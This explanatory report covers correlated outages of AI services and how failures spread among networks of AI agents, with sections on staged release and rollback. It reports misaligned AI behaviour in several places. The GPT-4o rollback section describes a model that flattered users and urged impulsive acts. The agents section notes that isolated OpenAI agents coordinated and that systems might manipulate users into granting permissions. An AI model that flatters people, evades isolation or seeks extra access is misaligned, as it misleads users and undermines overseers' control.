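SpaceXAI has confirmed that the Memphis fault stopped Grok and affected at least one customer. Anthropic is a customer there, and Claude's problems began within minutes of Grok's. The fault probably caused Claude's problems too, but neither company has confirmed this.

There are also reasons to doubt that the two failures had a shared cause. Anthropic also rents computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its "infrastructure issue" could have been elsewhere. According to Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1 jer nije mogao riješiti probleme*, Grok now uses two newer data centres, Colossus 2 and 3, which are more than ten miles from the one Anthropic leased. If that is right, a fault in one building would not explain both failures, although a fault in a shared power supply or network might. The order of the notices is little help,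 because they were only seven minutes apart and a status page records when a company posted a notice, not when the failure began.

OpenAI's failure has a weaker link to the other two. Nobody has shown that OpenAI was using the Memphis site in September 2026, and a routing error can happen without an outside cause. *Increased errors in the API* (2025) describes one at OpenAI in June 2025, when a wrongly configured rule sent requests to the wrong machines for 13 minutes and most of those requests failed.

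Some users suggested on social media that people who could not reach Claude or Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reported this as speculation, and nobody has published traffic figures to support it. The timing fits, since ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the others, and a surge can expose a routing fault that normally causes no trouble. But the surge may have been small. If ChatGPT normally handled 80 per cent of the three services' combined traffic, its load would have risen by only a quarter even if every user of the other two had switched.

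The effect would be much stronger if the service with 80 per cent of the traffic failed. If all its users moved to the other services, those services would have five times their usual load. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) describes a morning in June 2024 when ChatGPT was down for almost three hours while Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity had shorter failures. Displaced users are a more plausible explanation for those shorter failures, but this is also unconfirmed.

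Early reports also blamed Microsoft's cloud, Azure. RTTNews' *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026) reported that it was having outages. But CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that Azure's public dashboard showed no broad failure, and that Amazon's cloud and the network company Cloudflare had reported no major incidents. Some users had trouble with Google's Gemini as well, but Google did not confirm an outage.

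If three services each had one three-hour outage a month at random times, all three would be down together by chance about once in 1,600 years. With one outage a week each, it would happen about once in 20 years. Chance overlaps are more likely than this because outages are not spread evenly over the day. Engineers make most changes during working hours, when use is also highest. If the Memphis fault caused the problems at both Claude and Grok, only OpenAI's error has to be a coincidence, and two unrelated services with one such outage a month each would overlap about once in ten years.

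The cause made little difference that morning to customers who had planned to switch to another of these services as a backup, but it affects what they should do next. If two suppliers share a data centre, a customer can replace one with a supplier that uses a different site, but if the outages overlapped by coincidence, replacing a supplier would not prevent that from happening again.

### More disruption days, mostly at one company

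Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, has tried to count how often AI services fail, using reports that people in the United States submitted to its website Downdetector between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), Ookla counted a major disruption on any day when a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports for the whole period. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

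Ookla counted each service separately, so a day when two of them failed counts twice. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 disruption days in early 2026, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. The three services other than Claude had 12 in total, compared with at most six a year earlier, so their total at least doubled but did not rise eightfold.

The definition probably exaggerates Claude's share because the median covers the whole period, and Claude received almost no reports in early 2025 and many more from mid-July as its use grew. If a service has a median of 100 reports a day but, after rapid growth, receives 500 on an ordinary day, a day with slightly more than twice that ordinary number would count as a major disruption. ChatGPT was popular from the start, so it needs a much larger surge to qualify. It had only two disruption days in early 2026, although it accounted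 for four of the five days with the most reports for any AI service in the data, including one with about 68,000.

The companies' own records suggest that Claude failed more often than its rivals. *AI systems status report January 2026* (Tomas, 2026) lists 24 incidents on Anthropic's status page that month and 14 on OpenAI's, most of which lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Anthropic's number rose to 55 in February, according to *AI systems status report February 2026* (IsDown, 2026). But each company decides what to report and how serious to call it. Pulsetic lists OpenAI's incident of 3 September as minor, although Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT worldwide, the most in over a year.

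These counts don't show how often services fail together, which someone choosing a backup needs to know. If Claude's 39 days and Gemini's seven fell at random across the 90-day quarter, about three would coincide. Claude and ChatGPT would coincide on about one. More overlap would suggest a shared supplier or users moving from one service to the other. Ookla could check the overlap with data it already has.

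Ookla analyst Luke Kehoe calls AI a deeper single point of failure than the cloud alone, because a business that uses an AI service is exposed to faults at both the AI developer and the cloud company (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla*, 2026). In October 2025, one cloud failure at Amazon and another at Microsoft disrupted AI services whose developers were not at fault.

### Room for other providers' users

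After the September outage, Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, advised businesses to use several models and plan for failures. A single hospital can follow this advice easily, because its requests are a tiny part of any large provider's traffic. But if thousands of customers have the same plan, the remaining providers need enough spare capacity for all of them.

Suppose n equal providers each use a fraction u of their capacity C, so that the total demand is nuC. If k of them fail, the rest have a combined capacity of (n − k)C. They can serve everyone only if

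u ≤ (n − k)/n

| Providers | Failures to cover | Highest normal use | Extra capacity needed above normal demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 33% | 200% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 25% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% |

A second provider brings most of the protection against total failure, but having more than two reduces the share of capacity that must stand idle on a normal day to cover one failure. That share is half with two providers and a fifth with five. The five-region health service can cover one failure if each region normally sorts 2,000 patients a day and can sort 2,500.

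If three providers normally run at 90 per cent of capacity and one fails, the other two face demand equal to 135 per cent of their capacity. They can serve at most about three quarters of it, and may do worse because people and programs often resend requests that fail. If the overload stops a second provider, the last one faces 270 per cent of its capacity. One failure can thus bring down the rest, as in Sagan's example of the aircraft engines, even when the providers share no equipment.

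At least one large provider, Anthropic, had little spare computing capacity in early 2026. Before the Colossus 1 deal, it limited how much even paying customers could use Claude. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic planned to use the new capacity to raise those limits and to stop slowing some subscribers down at peak hours. The lease therefore reduced the risk of overload, but it also gave Anthropic and SpaceXAI a common supplier. Capacity that a provider rents for its own growth also does little for competitors' customers in an emergency, because the provider's own users soon fill it.

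Providers have little reason to pay for spare capacity for their competitors' customers. A health service can pay a second supplier to reserve capacity for it, but must check that the supplier has not promised the same machines to other customers. It can also reserve less capacity by using the backup only for urgent cases. If only a third of its patients need triage within the hour, the backup has to handle a third of the normal load, and the other patients can wait until the main system returns.

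### How concentrated the suppliers are

Financial regulators have the best official figures on shared AI suppliers because they already watch for failures that could affect many banks at once. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed banks, insurers and other firms about the AI they used. About a third of the applications came from outside suppliers. The top three suppliers in each category accounted for 73 per cent of the cloud providers that firms named, 44 per cent of the model providers and 33 per cent of the data providers.

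If the cloud for each of two AI services were chosen at random in these proportions, both would run on the same top-three cloud at least 18 per cent of the time. The figure for models would be at least 6 per cent. It is therefore easier to buy two different models than two that run on different clouds. However, the survey counted how often firms named a supplier, not how much work they gave it or how quickly they could replace it. Two services on the same cloud may also run in different data centres and have few failures in common.

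In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, listed dependence on a few suppliers among the main risks AI poses to the financial system. It recommended that authorities collect better data and check whether their rules were adequate. In October 2025, it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks. Under UK rules that took effect in January 2025, the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system. Regulators can then require the supplier to test how well it copes with disruption and report serious incidents.

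Rules that apply only to the most advanced models can miss these dependencies. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) criticises the European Union's AI Act for identifying systemic risk mainly by how much computation a developer used to train a model. A threshold based on computation could cover a huge model that few people use but miss a smaller one that many hospitals rely on. The paper distinguishes the failure of one widely used model from the simultaneous failure of several, and argues that regulators should assess both. The Memphis outage suggests that regulators also need to know where developers run their models.

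Developers do not usually publish this information. Dai argues that customers cannot judge the risk of another joint failure when providers do not explain the last one, and calls for them to map their dependencies. The health service could require each supplier by contract to name the data centres, clouds and login systems it relies on, and to report any change. The September outage shows why reporting changes matters, because a list that was correct in April 2026 would not have included Anthropic's lease in Memphis.

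### The price of a second supplier

Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, discussed backup models after an earlier Claude outage on 2 June 2026. It was cautious about switching automatically between models from different developers because this complicates systems and requires continuous testing of every model that might be used. If nurses must check 1,000 of a model's answers after each update, at ten minutes per answer, checking one update takes about 170 hours. If each supplier releases four updates a year, the checking takes about 670 hours a year for one supplier and about 1,300 for two.

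A backup is often less accurate than the main model, partly because staff have designed their instructions and procedures for the main one. During a three-hour outage, about 1,250 people would contact the health service. If the backup misclassifies 20 per cent of them and the main model would have misclassified 10 per cent, switching causes about 125 additional errors. That may still be better than leaving all 1,250 unsorted, but managers should decide before an outage whether to switch, and the staff on duty need to know that the backup is less accurate.

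Thoughtworks suggests avoiding these problems by running the same model with a different host. The answers should change little, so most of the existing tests still apply. A second host protects against a fault in one data centre but not against a flaw in the model. A second developer's model gives some protection against both, although models from different developers share many of their errors. The health service could reasonably choose a second host if its main concern is outages and a second developer if its main concern is wrong answers.

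As with the regional models, the program that switches between suppliers can itself fail. With two services and a switch that works 99.9 per cent of the time, patients are without a service for about nine hours a year. The figure would be 52 hours with only one service, and 19 minutes with two services and a perfect switch. Further spending should therefore go into making the switch more reliable before adding a third model.

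A second supplier also gives attackers another way in. It needs passwords and perhaps patient records, which criminals can steal at any time of year, even if the service needs the backup for only 50 hours of it. The service can reduce this risk by sending the backup a patient's current symptoms without their medical history, and by forbidding the supplier to keep this data. It should also send the backup a small share of its ordinary requests, to check that the connection works before an outage.

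The most independent backup may be something other than AI. Thoughtworks recommends that when an AI feature fails, a product fall back on a simpler method, such as keyword search. For the health service, sorting all 1,250 patients by hand during a three-hour outage would take about 70 nurses. If a fixed questionnaire first picked out the one patient in ten who might need urgent help, seven nurses could assess those patients while the others waited. The questionnaire would miss some emergencies that a model would catch, but it could run on the service's own computers, and a nurse could read it out over the telephone if those failed too.

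## How boundaries between systems limit the spread of a failure

A failure in one AI system can spread to another even if the two have different developers and data centres. Suppose the health service now runs 500 AI agents, 100 in each region, that book ambulances, order drugs, assign beds and update records. The agents send one another requests and results. If one misreads a stock level, others may order the wrong drugs or cancel operations. How far the error spreads depends on how many connections each agent has and how easily errors pass along them.

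### How far a fault spreads

The simplest calculation is the one epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. If each failed agent has k links to working agents and passes the fault along each link with probability t, the average number of further failures it causes is

R = kt

With 20 links and a 10 per cent chance per link, R is 2. One failure leads on average to two more, then four, then eight, and about 63 agents have failed after five rounds. With eight links, R is 0.8, so each round is smaller than the last and the fault dies out. The expected total, counting the first failure, is then

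1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) = 5

| Links per agent, at 10% each | R | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 or more | 1 or more | No limit except the size of the network |

Suppose a faulty agent has a 10 per cent chance of passing its fault along each of its links to other agents. In a network of unlimited size, going from eight links per agent to nine doubles the expected number of failures, and with a tenth link that number has no limit. In a real network, a fault slows down as fewer working agents remain. If each faulty agent initially passes the fault to two others on average (R = 2), a fault that takes hold would reach about 80 per cent of agents.

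Even when R is above 1, some faults die out by chance because the first few agents don't pass them on. About 18 per cent of faults die out this way when each agent has 20 links, and about two thirds do when each has 12. A service that has had three small incidents in a row may therefore still see the next fault spread across the country.

The service can reduce R by removing links or by making each link less likely to carry a fault. If it keeps 20 links per agent but adds checks that catch 60 per cent of bad messages, t falls to 4 per cent and R is again 0.8. It can also keep the links within each region and reduce the number between regions. A fault that takes hold in a region would then reach about 80 of its 100 agents. If each agent has 19 links inside its region and one outside, the fault crosses into other regions about eight times, which is enough to start faults in most of the country.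 If the region's agents have only ten outside links in total, it crosses less than once on average. So a network can look nearly decomposable, in Simon's sense, when judged by any one agent's links and still let faults spread between modules, because a large module can have many outside links in total.

### Time to step in

R measures how far a fault spreads but not how quickly. If the agents exchange messages every minute and R is 2, a fault could reach most of the 500 agents in about ten minutes. If they exchange results once a night, it would take more than a week. A duty manager who needs an hour to find and stop a faulty agent can contain the fault only in the second case.

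The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a well-known theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he rates technologies by their interactive complexity and by how tightly their parts are coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another through feedback loops and shared controls, in ways that operators did not plan and often cannot see. In a linear system, the parts have separate spaces and dedicated connections, and operators understand how one event causes another. A tightly coupled system moves quickly and has little slack, its steps cannot wait or change order, and only one method works. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step or improvise a substitute.

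Perrow argues that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because small failures combine in unexpected ways and staff have neither the time nor the understanding to stop them. Agents that write to one another in free text and act on the answers immediately would be both highly complex and tightly coupled. The health service could loosen the coupling by holding large drug orders for two hours and keeping three days of extra stock, so that a person has time to notice a strange order before patients go without medicine.

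Like Sagan, Perrow warns that extra safeguards can make matters worse. He argues that they do so by adding complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. A program that could pause any of the health service's agents would carry a similar risk, since it might wrongly classify a busy morning as a fault and stop them all.

Researchers who study organisations with unusually good safety records, such as aircraft carrier crews, doubt that such accidents are inevitable. They think training and a culture of reporting problems can prevent most of them. An analysis from aviation, *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, points out that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part. An accident in which every part worked may then be a failure of an interface, which designers can specify and test like any other part. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because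 there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling and it is easy to judge a system too complex after it has had an accident.

### Losses that divide and errors that copy

After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May applied the mathematics of ecosystems to banks. Haldane and May, in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), start from a result that May published in 1972. A large ecosystem with random links between species, each of which would be stable alone, becomes unstable when

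ma² > 1

where m is the average number of links per species and a is their average strength. With links of strength 0.2, 20 links per species give 0.8 and 30 give 1.2. Halving the strength of the links leaves room for four times as many of them, whereas halving t in the epidemic formula leaves room for only twice as many.

In their model of banks, extra links can stop a failure from spreading. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 million, including 20 million in loans to other banks, and has borrowed 20 million from other banks. It has 4 million in capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. A shock destroys a quarter of its assets other than those loans, or 20 million. The bank fails, and its lenders bear the 16 million that its capital cannot cover. Two lenders with the same balance sheet would lose 8 million each and fail too, but five would lose 3.2 million each and survive.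 However, if a shock is large enough to spread anyway, the extra links cause it to bring down more banks at each later stage.

The two models differ on links because a financial loss is split among the people who bear it, while an error is copied in full to everyone who receives it. If one region's sorting system fails and its 2,000 daily patients are split evenly among four neighbours, each gets 500. With more neighbours, each would get fewer. But if the region sends out a false warning about a drug, every neighbour receives the whole warning. The health service may therefore want many routes for transferring patients and few for passing on instructions.

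Haldane and May think loan losses were probably not the main way trouble spread between banks. Failing banks sold assets in a hurry, which lowered the value of similar assets at other banks. Banks that feared a shortage of cash also stopped lending, which led others to do the same. Neither effect weakens as it spreads. AI agents could cause a similar problem with the national ambulance fleet. If an agent predicts a shortage and reserves more ambulances than its region needs, fewer are left for other regions, whose agents then predict a shortage and reserve more as well. Limiting reservations would help, but banning messages between regions would not, because the agents can do this without communicating.

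Large banks linked to many small ones are a particular danger, and the epidemic formula shows how an average can hide it. Suppose 90 of a region's 100 agents have four links each and ten have 44. More than half of all links lead to one of the ten busy agents, so a spreading fault keeps reaching them. An agent that the fault reaches has, on average, 25 links besides the one the fault arrived by, which makes R about 2.5. Calculating R from the overall average of eight links per agent would give 0.8, which would seem safe.

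Haldane and May therefore recommend that regulators set the highest capital requirements for the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the system, instead of aiming for the same chance of failure at every bank. The equivalent for the health service would be to apply its strictest checks to the ten busy agents. Haldane and May also see a use for hubs such as clearing houses, provided that they are extremely robust. Each buyer and seller then needs only one link, to the clearing house, instead of links to many other traders. A single message exchange could similarly check every instruction between regions, but all the regions would then depend on it.

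They also recommend modularity, for example by separating banks' riskier trading from their ordinary business, and point to forests and power grids where separate compartments limit the spread of damage. However, the banks in their model are linked at random, so this advice comes from the comparison with other networks and not from the model. The physicist Neil Johnson objected to basing policy on such simple models without rigorous statistical checks, and compared it to flying in a paper plane enlarged to the size of a jumbo jet, according to Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?*

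### Springtails and seaweed

The theory that modules contain damage dates from the 1970s, but ecologists had little experimental evidence for it until *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact* (Gilarranz, 2017) reported a test on springtails, tiny arthropods that live in soil. The animals lived in patches joined by paths, with more paths between patches in the same module than between modules. The researchers let the population settle, removed most of the animals from one patch, and used image recognition to track the numbers in the other patches.

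In highly modular networks, the damage stayed within the module where it began. Distance from the disturbed patch does not alone explain this. *Networks on the workbench* (Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, 2014), an early account of the experiment, reports that among patches the same number of steps from the disturbed patch, those in its module had fewer animals left than those in other modules.

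The 2017 study also found a drawback to modularity, though in a computer model and not in the animals themselves. Without any disturbance, the more modular simulated networks had smaller total populations. The paths that spread damage also let animals move freely between patches when there is no disturbance. Even a small local disturbance cancelled out this drawback, because modularity protected most patches. Sales-Pardo's 2017 commentary, *The Importance of Being Modular*, adds that the more modular networks had larger populations after a strong disturbance. The size of the drawback is uncertain, since Gilarranz and colleagues compared networks of different modularity in 2014 and saw no difference in population size.

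*Modularity buffers the spread of spatial perturbations in macroalgal networks* (Mintrone, Rindi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later field experiment that found the same containment. The researchers set up three networks of seaweed plots, each with three modules. They stripped four plots in one module so that a low turf of algae could take hold and spread along thinned corridors. The turf mainly invaded the untouched plots in the same module. The experiment used only modular networks, so the evidence that a modular network resists better than a random one came from a model.

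Boundaries would slow transfers and duplicate work in the health service. The earlier figures were one regional failure every ten years and 1,000 million euros for a national one. If open connections turned one in ten regional failures into a national one, they would add about 10 million euros a year to the expected harm. Boundaries that prevented this would be worth having if the delays and duplicated work cost less than that. If connections turned only one regional failure in a thousand into a national one, boundaries would be worth about 100,000 euros a year, and the service would do better to leave the regions connected.

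Unlike operators of AI systems, the researchers in these experiments knew every path, because they had built them all and the springtails could not make new ones.

### Connections between AI agents

AI agents can affect one another through their permissions, messages, shared memory and shared software, and each of these channels needs a different kind of boundary.

Permissions determine which records an agent can change and which other systems it can use. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report on how people might lose control of AI, recommend giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task, a long-standing rule in computer security known as least privilege. They also advise operators to consider everything a tool would let the system do, and to test whether a failure could spread to connected systems. An agent that assigns hospital beds needs to read how urgent each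 case is, but not to change prescriptions. Without that permission, it can't corrupt the pharmacy's records directly, even if it fails badly. However, a person must step in whenever a task needs more access. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate users into granting extra permissions, so a limit is weak if any busy nurse can lift it.

Shared memory can spread one agent's error to many others. If all 100 agents in a region read the same file of notes, one false entry can reach 99 others, and even if each has only a 10 per cent chance of acting on it, about 10 will do so on average. The entry also stays in the file after the agent that wrote it is switched off. Separate files for each region would limit the damage, and a record of which agent wrote each entry would let staff find and delete everything a faulty agent had added.

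A service can make messages safer by limiting who may write to whom and by using fixed fields instead of free text. The message "ward 6 is clear" might mean that the ward is free of infection or has empty beds. A field for the number of empty beds is less likely to be misread.

Shared software is the hardest connection between systems to see. Two agents that aren't allowed to exchange messages may still be able to leave files in the same folder or change a program they both run. In July 2026, large numbers of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another managed to coordinate. An operator running many instances of an AI needs evidence that they cannot reach one another before treating them as separate systems.

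The health service could get some of that evidence by placing a harmless made-up fact, such as the name of a nonexistent ward, in one agent's memory and checking whether it reaches the others. If it repeats this with 50 agents and finds that they passed the fact directly to 60 others in total, R is about 1.2 for that kind of information. The test only reveals the paths that agents use in ordinary work, so a boundary may still leak even if the test finds no leaks.

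### When a boundary helps and when it doesn't

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns chiefly that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe. The report, written for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, covers groups of agents that a single organisation controls and describes six ways they can fail. Stricter boundaries would help with some of these failures but not others.

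| Type of failure | Example from Reid and colleagues | Effect of a stricter boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | A forecasting agent reads 10,500 units as 105,000, and other agents buy materials and book lorries to match | Helps if someone or something checks the figure |
| Communication failure | An agent reports that a fragile substation is "stable", and another tells the public that power is back | Helps if messages use defined terms |
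| Conformity bias | A group of planning agents adopts the first confident proposal | Helps if agents answer before they see other answers |
| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud-detection agents built on one model all miss the same scheme | None |
| Deficient theory of mind | One agent orders extra stock while another raises the price so far that nobody buys it | Can make it worse |
| Mixed motives | Agents pursue their own targets at the expense of the whole organisation | Little, if they still share resources |

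The examples are invented, and Reid and colleagues do not estimate how often each kind of failure happens. But they do give a reason to expect cascades. Agents based on language models tend to accept other agents' output, where a person might question an odd number. In the forecasting example, the false figure passes through four agents. If each agent after the first accepts the previous one's output 90 per cent of the time, the error reaches the last agent 73 per cent of the time. A check on the forecast that catches four errors in five would reduce this to about 15 per cent.

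R is only 0.9 in that chain, since each agent passes the error to at most one other. But each agent that receives the error adds to the cost, first with rush orders for materials, then overtime at the factory, then a fleet of lorries. R doesn't measure the cost of failures, so a service should also limit how much money an agent can commit, or how many patients it can affect, before a person reviews its decisions.

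Conformity bias violates the assumption that t stays the same. An agent might accept a false claim 5 per cent of the time when it comes from one other agent and 50 per cent of the time when it comes from five. Testing the network with a single faulty agent would then make it look safe. Reid and colleagues add that the risk is greater when no agent is assigned to challenge the others.

Monoculture collapse is a common-cause failure, so it can affect systems that have no connection to each other. The stock and pricing agents, by contrast, fail because they share too little information. Each responds sensibly to the same forecast, but neither has information about the other's plans. A boundary between them would block the message that could have prevented the company from filling a warehouse with unsold goods. The health service would have the same problem if one agent cancelled operations to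 free up beds while another sent the spare surgical staff home. When two decisions depend on each other, it would be better to give both to one agent, or to require the two agents to agree before either acts.

### Many bounded services instead of one agent

Some researchers think that very capable AI could be modular. K. Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the best-known case for this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that developers could build a large collection of services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources, instead of the single agent with general abilities and its own long-term goals that many discussions of advanced AI had assumed. Together, the services could provide the same abilities. One service might design a drug and another test the design. AI could also carry out the tasks involved in developing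 new services, so progress would not require a general agent that improves itself.

Under this arrangement, people could still decide what the services were for and compare the work of competing systems. If the health service wanted to reorganise its ambulances, one system could draft plans, another could look for flaws, and managers could choose a plan. Drexler thought developers could prevent the systems from colluding by making them different from one another and restricting what they remember and communicate. He did not rule out that people would build agents or misuse services.

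The independent writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems limited to giving advice would lose out to systems that act. An agent is faster and cheaper because it doesn't wait for a person to approve each step. It can also become more capable by choosing which data to collect, calculations to run and experiments to try. In the health service, approving 10,000 decisions a day at one minute each would take about 21 nurses. A manager with a tight budget would be tempted to remove that step, especially if the nurses almost always agreed with the system.

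Recent accounts of how organisations use AI partly support both writers. Reid and colleagues expect departments to automate their own work separately, which gives specialised agents much like Drexler's services. But an agent that handles new employees has to work with the agents that set up their computer accounts and pay, and letting these agents communicate directly saves time. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to give AI systems wider permissions in more critical settings. If they are right, the likely result is many specialised systems with more and more connections between them. This arrangement would have the variety of parts that Drexler wanted without the boundaries that were supposed to make it safe. Both reports describe expectations, and neither measures how quickly boundaries are disappearing.

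Even with firm boundaries around each task, services that each work correctly could cause harm in combination. Testing the interfaces between them helps only up to a point, because a hundred services can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, far more than anyone could test thoroughly. If the operator allows only 150 of those pairs to communicate, it can at least test every permitted connection, although longer chains may still behave unexpectedly.

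In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) may first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, though no single agent has those abilities. Developers who tested each agent separately could therefore miss it. The group resembles Drexler's collection of services, but the paper argues that the group needs its own safeguards. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade inside controlled markets that are closed or partly open to the outside economy and that use audits, reputations and human oversight as safeguards. The paper does not show that such markets would work. A partly open boundary would also have the problem that the regions had, since even a low chance of passing on each fault can add up when traffic is heavy.

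The pressure to connect systems is hard to resist because each new link has an obvious benefit, while the added risk falls on everyone. When every agent has eight links, a department can justify a ninth for its own agents by the hours it will save. It is unlikely to notice that if all departments do the same, the expected size of a failure doubles from five agents to ten. The health service could set a national limit on R and make departments pay for the checks needed to stay under it. To go from eight links to ten without raising R above 0.8, departments would have to reduce the chance that each link passes on a fault from 10 per cent to 8 per cent.

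## Staged release, rollback and withdrawal

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version of a model to a few users first and widens access as evidence comes in. This is the usual way to limit the damage from a fault in the new version. Limiting the links between agents doesn't help with such a fault, because every agent that uses the model gets it at the same time.

Suppose a developer has 10 million users and has just finished a new version of its model. A reversible release would have six steps:

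1. The developer gives the new version to 1 per cent of users and leaves the rest on the old one.
2. It monitors complaints, errors and a sample of conversations in both groups.
3. It compares the results with a trigger that it wrote down before the release, such as a certain number of complaints.
4. If the results reach the trigger, it carries out a rollback, which means putting everyone back on the old version.
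5. It finds and repairs the fault.
6. It gives the repaired version to 1 per cent of users again, because a repair can introduce faults of its own.

If the results stay below the trigger, the developer moves on to 10 per cent of users and then to everyone. It needs to write the trigger down before release, because afterwards it will have reasons to explain away a bad result. It also has to keep the old version ready to run and check that the old version can read any records the new one has created.

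### What a small release can reveal

If the developer takes three days to detect and reverse a fault, a release to 1 per cent of its 10 million users exposes 100,000 people, or 300,000 user-days. A full release would expose users for 30 million user-days. A fault that harms someone once in 10,000 user-days would harm about 30 people in the 1 per cent release and about 3,000 in the full release.

A small release is much less useful for finding rare harms. If a harm occurs at a rate of r per user-day, the chance of at least one case in N user-days is

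1 − e^(−rN)

The table applies this to a harm that occurs once per million user-days.

| Share of users | User-days in three days | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 10% | 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 100% | 30 million | 30 | Almost 100% |

The developer will see no case in the first stage about three times in four, and will then widen the release. It could instead extend the first stage to 30 days. Like three days at 10 per cent, this would produce an expected three cases and a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The slower route is safer if the harm is more common than expected, because each day's delay in noticing it exposes 100,000 people instead of a million. However, everyone else waits a month for a version that is probably better.

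A first stage without any cases is weak evidence of safety. At 95 per cent confidence, 300,000 user-days with no cases rule out only harms more frequent than about one in 100,000 user-days. A harm at that rate would affect 100 people a day after full release to 10 million daily users. This limit holds only if the developer hears about every case. For a harm that occurs once in a million user-days, the chance of a report in the first stage falls from 26 to 3 per cent if only one affected person in ten reports it. A three-day trial also cannot reveal a harm that takes a month of use to develop, however many people take part.

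For common problems, the trigger is hard to choose. Suppose users normally make one complaint per 1,000 user-days. The developer expects 300 complaints in the first stage and sets the trigger at 350. A harmless update will reach that number by chance about once in 500 releases, and one that raises complaints by a quarter will reach it about nine times in ten. But an update that raises complaints by 5 per cent will nearly always pass, and at full release it will cause 500 extra complaints a day. A lower trigger would catch more of these updates but also stop more harmless ones.

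### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and rolled it back within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that the model also supported delusions.

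OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

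ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each used it on at least one day a week, there were at least 70 million user-days per day on average, or about 280 million in the four days between the end of the release and the end of the rollback. A release to 1 per cent of users would have exposed fewer than 3 million user-days. These figures are rough because some people used other models.

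OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch thought the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the test results and user data were favourable, a decision it later called wrong.

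A longer trial with more users would probably not have helped, because people often enjoy flattery and the trial measured what they liked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI thinks this may have weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The trial's measures also included thumbs-up ratings, so the training and the trial could fail for the same reason.

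The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes may have caused the problem together. Because they were all part of one model, the rollback removed the good changes along with the bad. Smaller updates would have made it easier to find the cause and keep the good changes, but OpenAI would have had more releases to test.

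Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to announce even subtle updates. It also planned to offer some versions to volunteers before launch. Volunteers can explain what bothers them in more detail than a rating provides, but they may differ from ordinary users, especially from those in distress.

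By the three tests of reversibility, OpenAI could stop the faulty version and return to the earlier one within about two days of recognising the problem, but it could do little to undo the effects. For example, restoring the old version would not give someone back a job they had left on the model's advice.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

OpenAI itself decided when to roll back, but in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release.

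| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdraws them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

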